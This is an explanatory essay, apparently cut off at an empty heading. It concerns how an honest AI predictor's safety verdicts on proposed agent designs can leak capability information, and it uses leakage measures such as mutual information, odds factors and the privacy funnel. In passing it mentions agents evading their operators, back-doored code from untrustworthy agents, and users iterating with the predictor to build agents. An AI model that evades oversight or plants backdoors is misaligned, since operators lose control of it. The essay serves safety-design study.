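# Answer formats that give safety verdicts while withholding capability detail

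## What a safety answer is for and what it can give away

An AI predictor is a system that returns the probability that a statement is true. If it pursues no goals of its own and its probabilities are trustworthy, researchers could use it to check an AI agent, a system that plans and acts to reach a goal, before anyone builds it. The asker, who poses the question and reads the reply, would describe the agent and ask how likely it is to cause harm. The safety verdict is the part of the reply that answers this question.

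Whether an agent is dangerous depends partly on what it can do, so an asker who learns that a design is dangerous may also learn that it works. Information of this sort, which is useful to someone who wants to build a powerful agent, is capability detail. An answer format is a rule about which replies the predictor may give, such as a bare yes or no, a percentage, or a refusal. The format affects how much capability detail the asker learns along with the verdict.

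### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has proposed such a predictor, called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain a set of observations and weighs them against one another. An inference machine takes a question with its context (X) and a candidate answer (Y), and returns the probability of Y given X. The inference machine keeps no memory between queries, so the same query always gets the same probability, and any record of what an asker has already learned must be kept outside it.

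Bengio and his co-authors think that dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals and room to act. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals, and limit the AI's actions to outputting a number that has only one correct value.

Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for the predictor. Scientists could use it as a research tool, for instance to find the experiment that would best separate two theories. Developers could use it as a guardrail for an AI agent, blocking a proposed action if the predictor's estimate of the probability of harm exceeds a set threshold. It could also help people build safer and smarter AI, up to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans. Bengio and colleagues want it to help determine whether an assuredly safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to design one. They prefer it to an untrustworthy agent for this research because such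 an agent might propose code with back doors that its human readers cannot detect. They think humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one.

Leakage is how much an answer changes what the asker can believe about protected capability detail. It matters most for research verdicts, because they concern an agent that does not exist yet and the reader may be the person who would build it. The research question "If so, how?" is, on its face, a request for instructions. By contrast, a guardrail verdict concerns one action by an agent that already exists, and software can act on it without a human reading it.

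In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this gap. They aim to prevent accidental loss of control, and they write that "further measures are needed to prevent misuse". For example, a user could ask what to do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. This loop amounts to an agent even though the predictor has no goals. They look to technical guardrails, security around the system and law for protection.

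Later formal work does not close this gap. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that adds more than a set amount of risk when it runs behind its guardrail. The proof excludes deliberate human misuse, adversarial questions, and the safety of agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the Scientist AI, states the exclusion of misuse plainly. The system can withhold an answer when it predicts that releasing it would do harm, but its designers must first specify the harm, and the proof does not settle whether a stranger learning how to build a better agent should count.

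Honesty, the proposal's main focus, doesn't stop a safety answer from giving away capability detail and probably makes the problem worse. A calibrated predictor's probabilities match frequencies, so things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This makes its numbers more useful to a would-be builder than vague or biased ones.

### What the asker brings

How much an answer gives away depends on what the asker already has in hand.

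Some askers bring a design complete enough to build from and ask whether it is safe. In the predictor's terms, the design is the context X, and Y is a statement such as "this agent will copy itself to another computer within a year". These askers know every part and how the parts fit together, but they may well not know whether the design works, since building it to find out is expensive or dangerous. The answer gives them a probability of harm, which also hints at performance. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that the probability of losing control may rise with capability, because an AI needs enough skill at things like deception and cyberattack to free itself. A high probability of harm is therefore some evidence that the design is capable, though a design can also be dangerous because it is badly made.

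Other askers bring a rough idea, say a paragraph suggesting that agents would do better if they rehearsed their plans, which is too vague to build from. To assess it, a predictor that reasons as the Scientist AI should would have to spread its probability over the many ways of filling the idea in, including ways the asker has never thought of. Suppose it gives 60% to the statement "an agent built on this idea could evade its operators". The asker now has reason to think that many versions of the idea are potent and that it is worth developing. They can also add a detail, ask again, and keep the detail if the probability moves the way they want. After enough rounds they have a finished design that comes partly from the predictor's answers.

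Some askers request a design for an agent that does a particular job safely. They know what they want done but little about how to do it, so the answer supplies nearly everything. Limiting a system to scoring candidate answers gives little protection against such requests. Bengio and colleagues allow for machinery that generates answers in proportion to their probability, and they sketch a generator of this type for scientific experiments. Even without one, an asker could have another program write thousands of designs and submit each for scoring.

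An answer format that withholds capability detail is most useful when the asker submits a finished design, and less useful for a rough idea. It is almost useless when the asker requests a design, because the capability detail is the answer, and the choice is whether to trust that asker with it. The two questions that Bengio and his co-authors set for superintelligence are among the harder cases for such a format. "Is it possible at all?" is the broadest kind of rough idea, and a confident yes would already be valuable to anyone hoping to build a superintelligence.

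Someone other than the asker may also read the answer. A competitor who sees only the word "unsafe" and has never seen the design learns little except that somebody had a design worth asking about.

### Three levels of capability detail

Suppose a school canteen wants an AI agent to keep its storeroom stocked. The agent reads the menu, checks the shelves and orders from suppliers with the canteen's bank card. It has a memory of past orders. Before it sends an order, it simulates the coming week's cooking and corrects the order if the simulated kitchen runs out of something. The manager worries that the agent will spend money nobody approved, and asks a predictor whether it will.

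The least detailed thing an answer could give away is that the method works, meaning that an agent of this design keeps the storeroom stocked for a whole term without help. That fact contains no instructions, but it still helps a rival team choosing between this approach and three others, because the team can drop the others.

Disclosing which part makes the agent work reveals more. If a rival learns that the agent works because of the rehearsal and that the memory hardly matters, it knows where to put its effort and can apply the lesson to agents that have nothing to do with canteens.

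Instructions for carrying out the method reveal the most, because a rival can use them to build the agent. They include how many days ahead to rehearse, what data to train the simulated kitchen on, and what to do when the rehearsal and the actual delivery disagree.

Anyone who knows which part makes the agent work also knows that it works. A format can therefore reveal that the agent works and withhold the rest, but it cannot reveal which part matters without also revealing that the agent works. An asker with a finished design already has the instructions but doesn't know whether they are any good, so the facts left to protect are mostly that the design works and which part of it matters.

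### Prior belief, updated belief and odds

Judging whether an answer gave something away requires comparing what the asker believed before it (the prior belief) with what they should believe after it (the updated belief).

Suppose an engineer has the finished canteen design but hasn't built it, and she gives it a 20% chance of working. The predictor returns a verdict of "unsafe" on overspending. How much should she change her estimate?

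That depends on how often designs that work get this verdict, and how often designs that fail get it. A working agent places many orders, so it has many chances to overspend. A broken one mostly sits idle, though now and then it buys forty crates of leeks. Say that 60% of working designs get "unsafe", and 15% of failing ones. Now picture 100 designs that look as promising to her as this one:

- 20 of them work, and 12 of those get "unsafe".
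- 80 of them fail, and 12 of those get "unsafe" too.

Half of the 24 "unsafe" verdicts are on designs that work, so an "unsafe" verdict should raise her belief that the design works from 20% to 50%, even though the verdict did not include that information.

Odds give the same result with less effort. The odds on something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 20% is 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The "unsafe" verdict is four times as likely for a working design as for a failing one (60% against 15%). That ratio is the odds factor of the answer, and the rule for updating is a multiplication:

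updated odds = prior odds × odds factor

Here that is 1/4 × 4 = 1, or odds of 1 to 1. Probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the probability is 1/(1 + 1) = 50%.

She would also have learned something from a "safe" verdict. It goes to 40% of working designs and 85% of failing ones, so it multiplies the odds that a design works by about 0.47. Only 8 of the 76 designs with that verdict work, so her belief that the design works would have dropped to about 11%.

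Once the predictor's habits are fixed, the odds factor is the same for every asker with that design, whatever their prior. A factor of 4 takes someone at 1% to about 4%, and someone at 50% to 80%. Factors also multiply over successive answers, as long as each is calculated for someone who has seen the earlier ones. If a second answer has a factor of 3, the engineer goes from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 3 to 1, which is 75%. In their 2026 proof, Bengio and colleagues measure changes in the risk of harm by the logarithm of the odds, so the logarithms of successive factors add.

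### The available formats

The Scientist AI's native output is an exact probability. Most other formats give less information, and a few give different information. If the predictor puts the chance that the canteen agent spends unapproved money in its first year at 13.7%, the manager might see any of the following.

| Format | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Exact probability | 13.7% |
| Rounded probability | About 10% |
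| Risk category | Medium, on a scale of low, medium and high |
| Yes/no verdict | Not safe to build (the limit is 5%) |
| Comparison | Riskier than the same agent without a bank card |
| Conditional answer | Safe, provided that a person approves every order |
| Refusal | No answer |

A refusal belongs in the table because not answering can also change beliefs. The table leaves out anything that accompanies the answer, such as its wording or the trace of supporting reasoning that the 2026 design can attach to a number.

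### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody has built a predictor of this kind. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues lists requirements for the step that turns raw text into training data but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars for the next phase of development. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, and the Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail. Bengio told CBS News (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*) that LawZero had shifted its research towards goals that could have an earlier impact. A predictor that can advise on the design of advanced agents is presumably further off than the guardrail.

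Because nobody can test an answer format on the real thing, the evidence has to come from neighbouring fields. Privacy theory studies how much a published statistic can reveal about one person in a dataset. Query auditing studies when a database should refuse a question, given the answers it has already provided. Both fields offer proofs, but the secret they protect is usually an entry in a table, which is much more sharply defined than a secret like "the rehearsal step is what makes this agent work". Arms-control verification is a closer match because inspectors try to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning how it works. Their task is simpler in one respect, since they need a verdict on one object at a time and don't face a stream of follow-up questions about slightly different ones. Experiments on current language models show how answers in ordinary language behave,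 but these models are less honest and less well calibrated than the predictor should be.

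## Deciding what to protect and measuring what an answer reveals

To measure what an answer format reveals, a designer first names the verdict, then names the protected fact (the capability detail the asker should not learn), then estimates how the two are related. The designer can then calculate the leakage. Most mistakes probably happen before this calculation, because "capability detail" is too vague to measure until someone lists the possibilities and assigns each a probability.

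### Naming the verdict and the protected fact

The verdict should concern a statement that will turn out true or false, such as "within a year, this agent will take an action that its operators have forbidden". The question "Is it safe?" is too vague for anyone to estimate how often a capable design would get a "no". The designer also has to list the replies that the format allows.

The protected fact's possible values also need counting. The claim that the method works has two, true and false. The question of which part makes it work has as many possible answers as the design has parts, perhaps a dozen. Instructions for building the agent have more possible versions than anyone could write out.

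The length of that list limits how much an answer can reveal. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, prove that an answer with only two possible values leaks at most one bit, meaning it can at most double the asker's average chance of guessing any feature of the secret. That doubling does no harm when the asker has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a set of instructions, but it gives certainty to an asker who has a 50% chance of being right about whether a method works.

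Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023) draw a similar contrast in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*. Because Dwork and Naor had shown that disclosure can't be prevented absolutely, they propose a definition of privacy that allows disclosure of features with little uncertainty to begin with and protects the highly uncertain ones. They prove guarantees against a large class of adversaries, whatever those adversaries believed beforehand. This definition can protect building instructions, which are highly uncertain. But whether the method works is a feature with little uncertainty, so it would be disclosed, and that is a problem when the asker has a finished design and this is the main thing left to hide.

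### Estimating how the two go together

Suppose an agent designed to look after a company's computers depends on one untried method, which has a 20% chance of working. If the method works, the agent is unsafe with probability 0.7, since an agent good enough to run the network is also good at getting round its operators' restrictions. If the method fails, the probability is 0.1. Suppose also that the predictor gives a yes/no verdict and is always right. The expected numbers for 100 such designs are as follows.

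| | Verdict "unsafe" | Verdict "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method works | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Method fails | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Of the 22 "unsafe" verdicts, 14 are for designs that work, so an "unsafe" verdict raises the asker's belief that the design works from 20% to about 64%. A "safe" verdict lowers it to about 8% (6 in 78).

The weak point of this calculation is the 0.7 and the 0.1, because nobody has a record of a hundred advanced agent designs and how they turned out. The predictor could estimate these figures itself, since they are probabilities of statements, but the estimates also reveal something about capability, so whoever reads them must be someone the designer trusts. Otherwise, the designer can guess, then repeat the calculation with figures that are worse for secrecy.

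### Mutual information

Write C for the protected fact and A for the answer. Mutual information is the average number of bits that the answer gives about the fact:

I(C; A) = sum over all c and a of P(c, a) × log₂( P(c | a) / P(c) )

The fraction compares the asker's belief in c after the answer with their belief before it, and the sum averages the logarithm of that fraction over all possible outcomes. The result equals the asker's uncertainty before the answer, measured as Shannon entropy, minus their average uncertainty after it. A 20/80 split has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and the average after the verdict is 0.51 bits, so the verdict leaks about 0.21 bits. *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) interprets entropy as the average number of yes/no questions needed to pin down the secret. By that interpretation, the asker needs about a fifth of a question fewer on average after the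 verdict.

The "unsafe" verdict raises the asker's belief in the method from 20% to 64%, but it also raises their uncertainty from 0.72 to 0.95 bits, because 64% is closer to 50% than 20% is. A designer who measures only the asker's uncertainty would therefore count the most revealing answer as a gain for secrecy.

A worse problem is that averaging can make a program look safer even though it is more likely to reveal the whole secret. *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow* (Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi, 2010) retells an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith in which the secret is a random number from 0 to 65,535. One program prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. A second program always prints only the number's last three binary digits. Measured by mutual information, the first program leaks less, about 2.2 bits against 3.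 But someone who reads the first program's output can name the secret one time in eight, compared with one time in 8,192 for the second.

An answer format can fail in the same way. Suppose a predictor returns a blank page 99 times in 100 and otherwise prints whether the method works. The leakage measured by mutual information is 0.007 bits, but one asker in a hundred learns the full answer.

Remaining uncertainty can also make a protected fact seem safer than it is when the fact has many possible values. For example, an answer might leave the asker 50% sure that one particular component makes the agent work, with the other 50% spread evenly over 1,024 alternatives. Six bits of uncertainty remain, but the asker's first guess will be right half the time.

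### The gain in the chance of guessing right

A more direct measure is how much more often the asker's best guess is right. Before the answer, the best guess is the likeliest value of C. After it, the best guess is whatever has become likeliest:

gain = sum over all a of P(a) × max P(c | a) − max P(c)

In the example, the best guess without a verdict is "fails", which is right 80% of the time. With the verdict, the best guess is "works" after "unsafe" and "fails" after "safe", which is right for about 14 + 72 = 86 designs in every 100, a gain of 6 percentage points. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) defines this difference as additive leakage. Smith instead used the ratio of the two chances, here 86/80 or 1.075. Issa and colleagues prefer the ratio because secrets such as passwords are so hard to guess that even a disastrous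 increase in the chance of guessing them looks tiny as a difference. For a yes/no fact, the difference is easier to read.

The gain doesn't count a change of belief that leaves the asker's best guess the same. An asker who gives the method a 5% chance of working moves to 27% on hearing "unsafe" and would still bet against it. The gain is therefore zero, even though 27% may be enough to persuade a laboratory to spend a month on the method. With these numbers, the gain is zero for every asker who starts below 12.5% or above 75%. *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* makes the same criticism of measures based on the most likely value, which disregard what leaks about less likely values.

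Issa and colleagues fix this by letting the adversary try to guess any feature connected to the secret, including features the designer never thought of, and taking the largest ratio. They call the logarithm of that ratio maximal leakage. It equals the logarithm of a sum over the possible answers, where each answer contributes the highest probability that any value of the secret gives it. Here the sum is 0.7 for "unsafe" plus 0.9 for "safe", or 1.6. On average, nobody's chance of guessing anything about the method can rise by more than a factor of 1.6, whatever they believed before, provided they thought both values possible. The maximal leakage is therefore 0.68 bits, more than three times the mutual information.

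This measure is still an average over answers. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) refines it by giving each answer its own figure. An "unsafe" verdict multiplies the asker's chance of guessing correctly by up to 3.2 (from 20% to 64%), and a "safe" one by about 1.15.

### The worst-case odds factor

In the example the odds factor of "unsafe" is 0.7/0.1 = 7, and that of "safe" is 0.3/0.9, or one third. The worst-case odds factor is the largest that any answer can produce in either direction:

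worst factor = max over a, c and c′ of P(a | c) / P(a | c′)

The worst factor here is 7. Differential privacy, a guarantee from the study of databases, works by capping this number. Like any odds factor, it is the same for every prior. Because it is not an average, harmless answers don't mask a rare catastrophic one. For example, a predictor that returns 99 blank pages and one full disclosure has an infinite worst factor.

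But the worst factor doesn't account for rarity. If a format could produce a revealing reply only once in a million years of use, and only for designs that work, its worst factor would also be infinite. A designer who insisted on a finite one would have to redesign a good format. The factor also means little without a prior. Multiplying the odds by 7 takes someone from 1% to under 7%, which probably changes nothing, and from 50% to 87.5%, which might lead them to start a project. Because the definition counts shifts in both directions, it treats an answer that makes the asker give up on a method the same as one that leads them to build it.

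No single measure is best for every purpose. For a yes/no fact such as "the method works", the worst-case factor is the best starting point, since a designer can multiply it by any plausible prior and see the resulting belief. Mutual information is better for comparing formats and for proofs.

### A ceiling on leakage

One of those proofs shows that if a verdict depends on capability only through safety, it cannot reveal more about capability than about safety. This condition means that, among equally safe designs, those that work and those that fail get each verdict at the same rate. If S is whether the design is really safe, then I(C; A | S) is what the answer A reveals about capability C to someone who already knows S.

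1. Add up what the answer reveals about S and C together, taking S first. The total is I(S; A) + I(C; A | S).
2. The condition makes I(C; A | S) zero, because once S is known the answer has no further connection to C. The total is therefore just I(S; A).
3. Add up the same total with C first. It is I(C; A) + I(S; A | C).
4. Both routes give the same total, so I(C; A) = I(S; A) − I(S; A | C). Information is never negative, so I(C; A) is at most I(S; A).

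In the example, the verdict reveals 0.76 bits about safety. Of these, 0.55 would be new even to someone who already knew whether the method works, and the remaining 0.21 are the leakage. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) uses the same subtraction to bound leakage in general. The ceiling, that a verdict leaks no more about the method than it reveals about safety, also holds for maximal leakage and for the worst-case odds factor. It can fail for the gain in guessing, because a noisy verdict may leave the best guess about safety unchanged but still change a nearly even guess about the method.

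The condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose an operator sets the predictor to return "unsafe" for every design that works and "safe" for every design that fails, because capable agents seem frightening and broken ones seem harmless. The verdict then reveals 0.21 bits about safety and 0.72 bits about capability, which is all the information there is about whether the design works.

How useful the ceiling is depends on the last term in the subtraction, I(S; A | C). If a design is unsafe exactly when its method works, someone who knows C already knows S, so that term is zero and the verdict leaks as much about capability as it reveals about safety. Calmon and colleagues show that this happens whenever the protected fact fully determines the useful information. Rewording the answer or adding noise doesn't help, because any change that reduces what it reveals about capability reduces what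 it reveals about safety by the same amount. With 0.99 and 0.01 in place of 0.7 and 0.1, the example comes close to this case, since the verdict reveals 0.73 bits about safety and leaks 0.65 bits about capability. Designs for very powerful agents may also be close to it, if Bengio and colleagues are right that the probability of losing control may rise with capability.

Part of the safety question has nothing to do with capability. For example, whether outsiders can hijack the agent through an unprotected network connection may not depend on the method, in which case an answer confined to that question reveals nothing about the method.

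The results of Calmon and colleagues imply that when the underlying safety assessment has only two possible values, any answer that carries information about it also leaks something about the protected fact, unless the two are completely unrelated. If the assessment has more possible values than the protected fact, there is always some answer that is informative about the assessment and leaks nothing about the protected fact. That answer may carry very little information, though, and the information may concern a detail of the assessment that nobody asked about.

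### The privacy funnel

A designer usually has a minimum in mind for how useful the verdict must be and wants the least leakage compatible with it. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, turned this into an optimisation problem. Their setting is a user who shares some data with an analyst in return for a service and wants to keep a related fact private. Calmon and colleagues give the example of film ratings that betray a person's politics. In the notation used here, the funnel is

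minimise I(C; A) over all answer formats for which I(S; A) ≥ R

where R is the required number of bits about safety, and the answer again depends on C only through S. The name plays on the information bottleneck, an older method that compresses data as far as possible while preserving what the data reveal about a related variable. The funnel preserves the data and squeezes out what they reveal about the related variable.

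Makhdoumi and colleagues chose mutual information as the measure of leakage partly because limiting it also limits other measures. They prove that, for an adversary whose loss from bad guesses is bounded, seeing the answer can reduce the expected loss by at most 2√2 × L × √I, where L is the largest possible loss and I is the mutual information in natural-log units. The bound is loose. For the verdict in the example, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess, it allows an improvement of more than 1, which no guesser could achieve, while the real improvement is 0.06. Guaranteeing an improvement of no more than 0.06 with this bound would require a leakage of about 0.0006 bits. Mutual information therefore gives general protection only when it is very small.

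In the running example, the choice of format can reduce leakage only slightly, because the correlation between safety and capability determines most of it. The full verdict reveals 0.76 bits about safety and leaks 0.21 bits about capability, or 0.27 bits leaked per bit about safety. A designer who needs only 0.4 bits about safety could return the verdict for about half of queries, chosen at random, and nothing for the rest, which would leak 0.11 bits. A formula in Calmon and colleagues for the lowest achievable ratio gives 0.24 with these numbers, so any format that reveals 0.4 bits about safety would leak at least 0.09.

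An answer can give more useful information without leaking more when it draws on a detailed assessment that already includes whether the method works, as a predictor's internal assessment presumably would. *Robust Privatization with Non-Specific Tasks and the Optimal Privacy-Utility Tradeoff* (Liu and Wang, 2020) solves this case exactly. Up to a threshold, the answer can give useful information with no leakage, and beyond it the leakage grows linearly. The definition of "useful" is again a problem, because the basic funnel values every bit of the assessment equally and an asker wants particular ones. Liu and Wang therefore list several tasks that the recipient might have and require the release to serve all of them.

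No known efficient method is guaranteed to find the funnel's best format in general. The problem is not convex, so an improvement procedure can get stuck at a format that no small change improves but that is not the best. Makhdoumi and colleagues offer a procedure that starts with a separate answer for every possible value of the data. It repeatedly merges the two answers whose merger cuts leakage most while keeping the information disclosed about the data at or above R, and stops when no merger is allowed. For a predictor, this would yield a short list of broad categories, each standing for many different assessments.

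### Counting only belief in the harmful answer

Mutual information treats all learning as leakage, including an asker's growing confidence in something false or harmless. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, object to this in the context of language models that might help someone build a weapon. If a would-be attacker comes away convinced of a harmless answer to a dangerous question, the model's provider has nothing to worry about, yet a cap on mutual information would count this as a failure. Their measure, impermissible information leakage, looks only at belief in the harmful answer:

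leakage = (belief after) × log( belief after / belief before )

If there are several harmful answers, the formula adds their terms. Because it multiplies by the final belief, an adversary who goes from 10% to 90% scores a hundred times higher than one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9%, even though both have multiplied their belief by nine. The accompanying experiments showed that language models can leak a measurable amount of hazardous knowledge through answers that look harmless.

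In the running example, the harmful answer is "the method works". An "unsafe" verdict scores 0.64 × log₂(0.64/0.20), or about 1.06 bits. A "safe" verdict scores about −0.11 bits because it lowers belief in the harmful answer. Weighted by how often each verdict occurs, the expected score is 0.15 bits, compared with 0.21 bits for mutual information. Because scores can be negative, many answers that slightly lower belief in the harmful answer could offset a few very revealing ones and keep the average low. A designer should therefore also check the highest score of any single answer.

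The asymmetry also suits weapons better than research. Someone who wrongly concludes that a synthesis route fails gains nothing, but a laboratory that correctly learns that a method fails can move its staff to another. Whether that counts as leakage depends on a judgement about competitors, and a designer who decides it does should use mutual information or the odds factor instead.

### When the asker's knowledge differs from the designer's assumption

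All the figures for mutual information and guessing assume the asker starts at 20%. Askers will start at different percentages, so the same always-right verdict will leak different amounts to them.

| Asker's prior | After "unsafe" | After "safe" | Mutual information (bits) | Gain in guessing right | Worst odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 2% | 0.07 | 0 points | 7 |
| 20% | 64% | 8% | 0.21 | 6 points | 7 |
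| 50% | 87.5% | 25% | 0.30 | 30 points | 7 |
| 90% | 98% | 75% | 0.10 | 0 points | 7 |

If a designer plans for an asker with a 20% prior and the actual asker has a 50% prior, the designer underestimates the gain in guessing by a factor of five. *Bayes Security* (2020) distinguishes the analyst, who wants to know the worst case, from the individual user, who mostly wants to know the threat under the prior that fits them. Someone designing an answer format for many askers is in the analyst's position. Glukhov and colleagues therefore require their bound to hold for the worst prior in a set.

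Priors can also be wrong. Hamadou and colleagues note that an adversary may rely on outdated data or planted lies, so they measure how often the guess that follows from the adversary's mistaken beliefs is actually right. In one of their examples, the secret is a number from 0 to 3, and the output shows only whether it is in the lower or upper half. Someone misled about whether the number is odd or even guesses wrong every time, and the output doesn't reveal the error. Relying on askers to be misled would still be unwise, because a different output can reveal the mistake, as another of their examples shows.

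Extra knowledge does more damage than an unexpected prior because it can change the odds factor itself. Hamadou and colleagues describe a parliament in which as many members voted against removing the minimum wage as there are Labour members. Labour appears to have voted against as a block, until it emerges that exactly one Conservative voted against too. Most people can't identify anyone from this, but someone who knows where each member stands from left to right can name the likely Conservative rebel and the likely Labour member who voted for removal.

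Something similar can happen with the network agent. Suppose the 10% risk when the method fails comes from ordinary faults, such as a badly set permission, which are equally common in designs that work. A careful asker tests for these faults and cuts the risk from them to 1%. Now 67% of working designs and 1% of failing ones get an "unsafe" verdict. The odds factor is 67 instead of 7, and a single "unsafe" raises the asker's probability that the method works from 20% to 94%. The maximal leakage ratio rises only from 1.6 to 1.66, because it averages over both verdicts and a "safe" verdict is no more revealing than before.

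Issa and colleagues define a version of their measure for an adversary with given side information. A designer can recompute any of the other measures in the same way, by replacing the 0.7 and the 0.1 with the figures that hold for someone who has that information. But the designer first has to anticipate what an asker might know. In this example, the most dangerous asker is also the most conscientious one, who tested the design thoroughly before asking whether it was safe.

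## Giving a yes/no verdict

A yes/no verdict is about the least information a predictor can return and still stop someone from building a dangerous agent. It is too short to contain building instructions, but it can reveal whether a method works.

### The one-bit limit

Suppose the predictor returns "unsafe" with probability q and "safe" otherwise. Before the reply arrives, the asker's uncertainty about it is its Shannon entropy:

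H(A) = −q × log₂ q − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

H(A) is largest at q = 50%, where it is exactly 1 bit. The leakage I(C; A) equals H(A) minus the uncertainty about the reply that remains for someone who already knows the protected fact. This uncertainty is never negative, so the leakage is at most H(A), and therefore at most 1 bit, however complicated the protected fact is. The network agent's verdict, at 0.21 bits, is well below this limit.

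The limit applies to average leakage, and a single answer can exceed it. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 training recipes produces a working agent, only a working agent is dangerous, and the asker submits a recipe at random. The average leakage is about 0.01 bits because the reply is nearly always "safe". But an asker who gets "unsafe" has found the right recipe and learned 10 bits.

The limit also assumes exactly two possible replies. If the predictor sometimes returns nothing, there are three, and the limit rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The limit applies to each answer separately, so the answers to twenty well-chosen yes/no questions could pick out one possibility from about a million.

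### What one bit can be worth

Suppose a rival laboratory knows the network agent's method but doubts that it works. Developing it would take 10 staff-years, and success would be worth 30. At a 20% chance of success, the expected return is 6 staff-years, less than the 10 required, so the laboratory doesn't try. An "unsafe" verdict raises the chance to 64% and the expected return to about 19 staff-years, so the laboratory goes ahead. Since 22% of verdicts are "unsafe" and each brings an expected net gain of about 9 staff-years, learning the verdict is worth about 2 staff-years to the laboratory on average.

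The same verdict is useless to a laboratory that starts at 90%, which would go ahead even after "safe", and to one that starts at 1%, which would stay away even after "unsafe". A yes/no verdict matters most to people whose starting estimate is near the point where they would change their decision.

The atomic bomb is the best-known case. Many Allied and German scientists had thought such a weapon impossible, or too expensive to attempt in wartime. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, writes that when the bomb destroyed Hiroshima "the biggest secret was out", namely that such a weapon was possible. Other countries now knew that they could succeed if they matched American knowledge and resources. It is hard to tell how much this sped up their programs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, but Stalin probably already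 knew of the American project from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and the American government published a history of the project within days of Hiroshima.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that stored information quickly loses its value because the world changes (Wiener, in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*). A format that hides whether a method works therefore keeps that secret only until somebody demonstrates the method in public.

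### "Safe", "unsafe" and "not cleared"

A designer can choose which two replies the predictor gives. If the negative reply is "not cleared" instead of "unsafe", it describes the outcome of the assessment rather than the agent, so it can cover both designs the predictor found dangerous and designs it could not reach a verdict on, perhaps because the description was incomplete.

Suppose the predictor can't settle 30% of network-agent designs, and that this rate is the same for designs that work and designs that fail. Suppose also that the asker's starting probability is 20%. The table compares a format that always settles the question with one that merges the unsettled cases into "not cleared".

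| Reply | Working designs that get it | Failing designs that get it | Odds factor | Belief that the method works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 70% | 10% | 7 | 64% |
| "Safe" | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 8% |
| "Not cleared" | 79% | 37% | 2.1 | 35% |
| "Cleared" | 21% | 63% | 0.33 | 8% |

Merging cuts the leakage from 0.21 bits to about 0.09. The whole reduction comes from the unfavorable verdict revealing less, since "cleared" reveals exactly as much as "safe" did. The drawback is that, in every 100 designs, about 23 of the 78 safe ones are not cleared. Deliberately adding noise to verdicts involves a similar tradeoff.

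A "not cleared" verdict is no longer vague if the asker can find out the reason for it. Someone who completes the description, resubmits it and again gets "not cleared" can rule out an incomplete description as the reason, and their belief that the design works rises towards 64%. The verdict is also less vague if the designs that the predictor can't settle are mostly the novel ones that work. If it can't settle 60% of working designs and 10% of those that don't work, "not cleared" multiplies the asker's odds by 4.6 and raises their belief to 54%.

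The US Atomic Energy Commission faced the same choice when physicists outside the weapons programme began publishing books and articles on how to make a bomb. According to Shapin, censoring a text would confirm that it contained real secrets, and approving it would seem to confirm that its contents were correct. The commission made "no comment" its standard policy. That reply reveals little as long as the commission uses it for both accurate and inaccurate texts.

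### High and low thresholds

A predictor that outputs a probability needs a threshold to give a yes/no verdict. Suppose its estimates of harm for 100 designs, 20 of which work, are as follows.

| Estimated probability of harm | Working designs | Failing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 1 | 40 |
| 1% to 10% | 3 | 24 |
| 10% to 50% | 6 | 12 |
| Over 50% | 10 | 4 |

With a threshold of 50%, only 14 designs get the verdict "unsafe", and 10 of them work, so the verdict raises the asker's belief that a design works from 20% to 71%. With a threshold of 1%, 59 designs get that verdict and 19 of them work, so the asker's belief rises only to 32%. The verdict is weaker evidence at the lower threshold because it covers many more designs that don't work.

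The threshold has the opposite effect on a "safe" verdict. At the 50% threshold, "safe" leaves the asker's belief that the design works at about 12%. At the 1% threshold, it lowers that belief to about 2%, since only 1 of the 41 designs that pass works. A cautious threshold is therefore better at hiding that a method works and worse at hiding that it fails. If the main fear is that a verdict will encourage somebody to build, a cautious threshold serves both safety and secrecy. The drawback is that 40 failing designs get "unsafe", though many of them would have done no harm.

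The asker must not be able to choose the threshold. Otherwise, they could ask about one design at 1%, 10% and 50% and read off its row in the table.

### Information barriers

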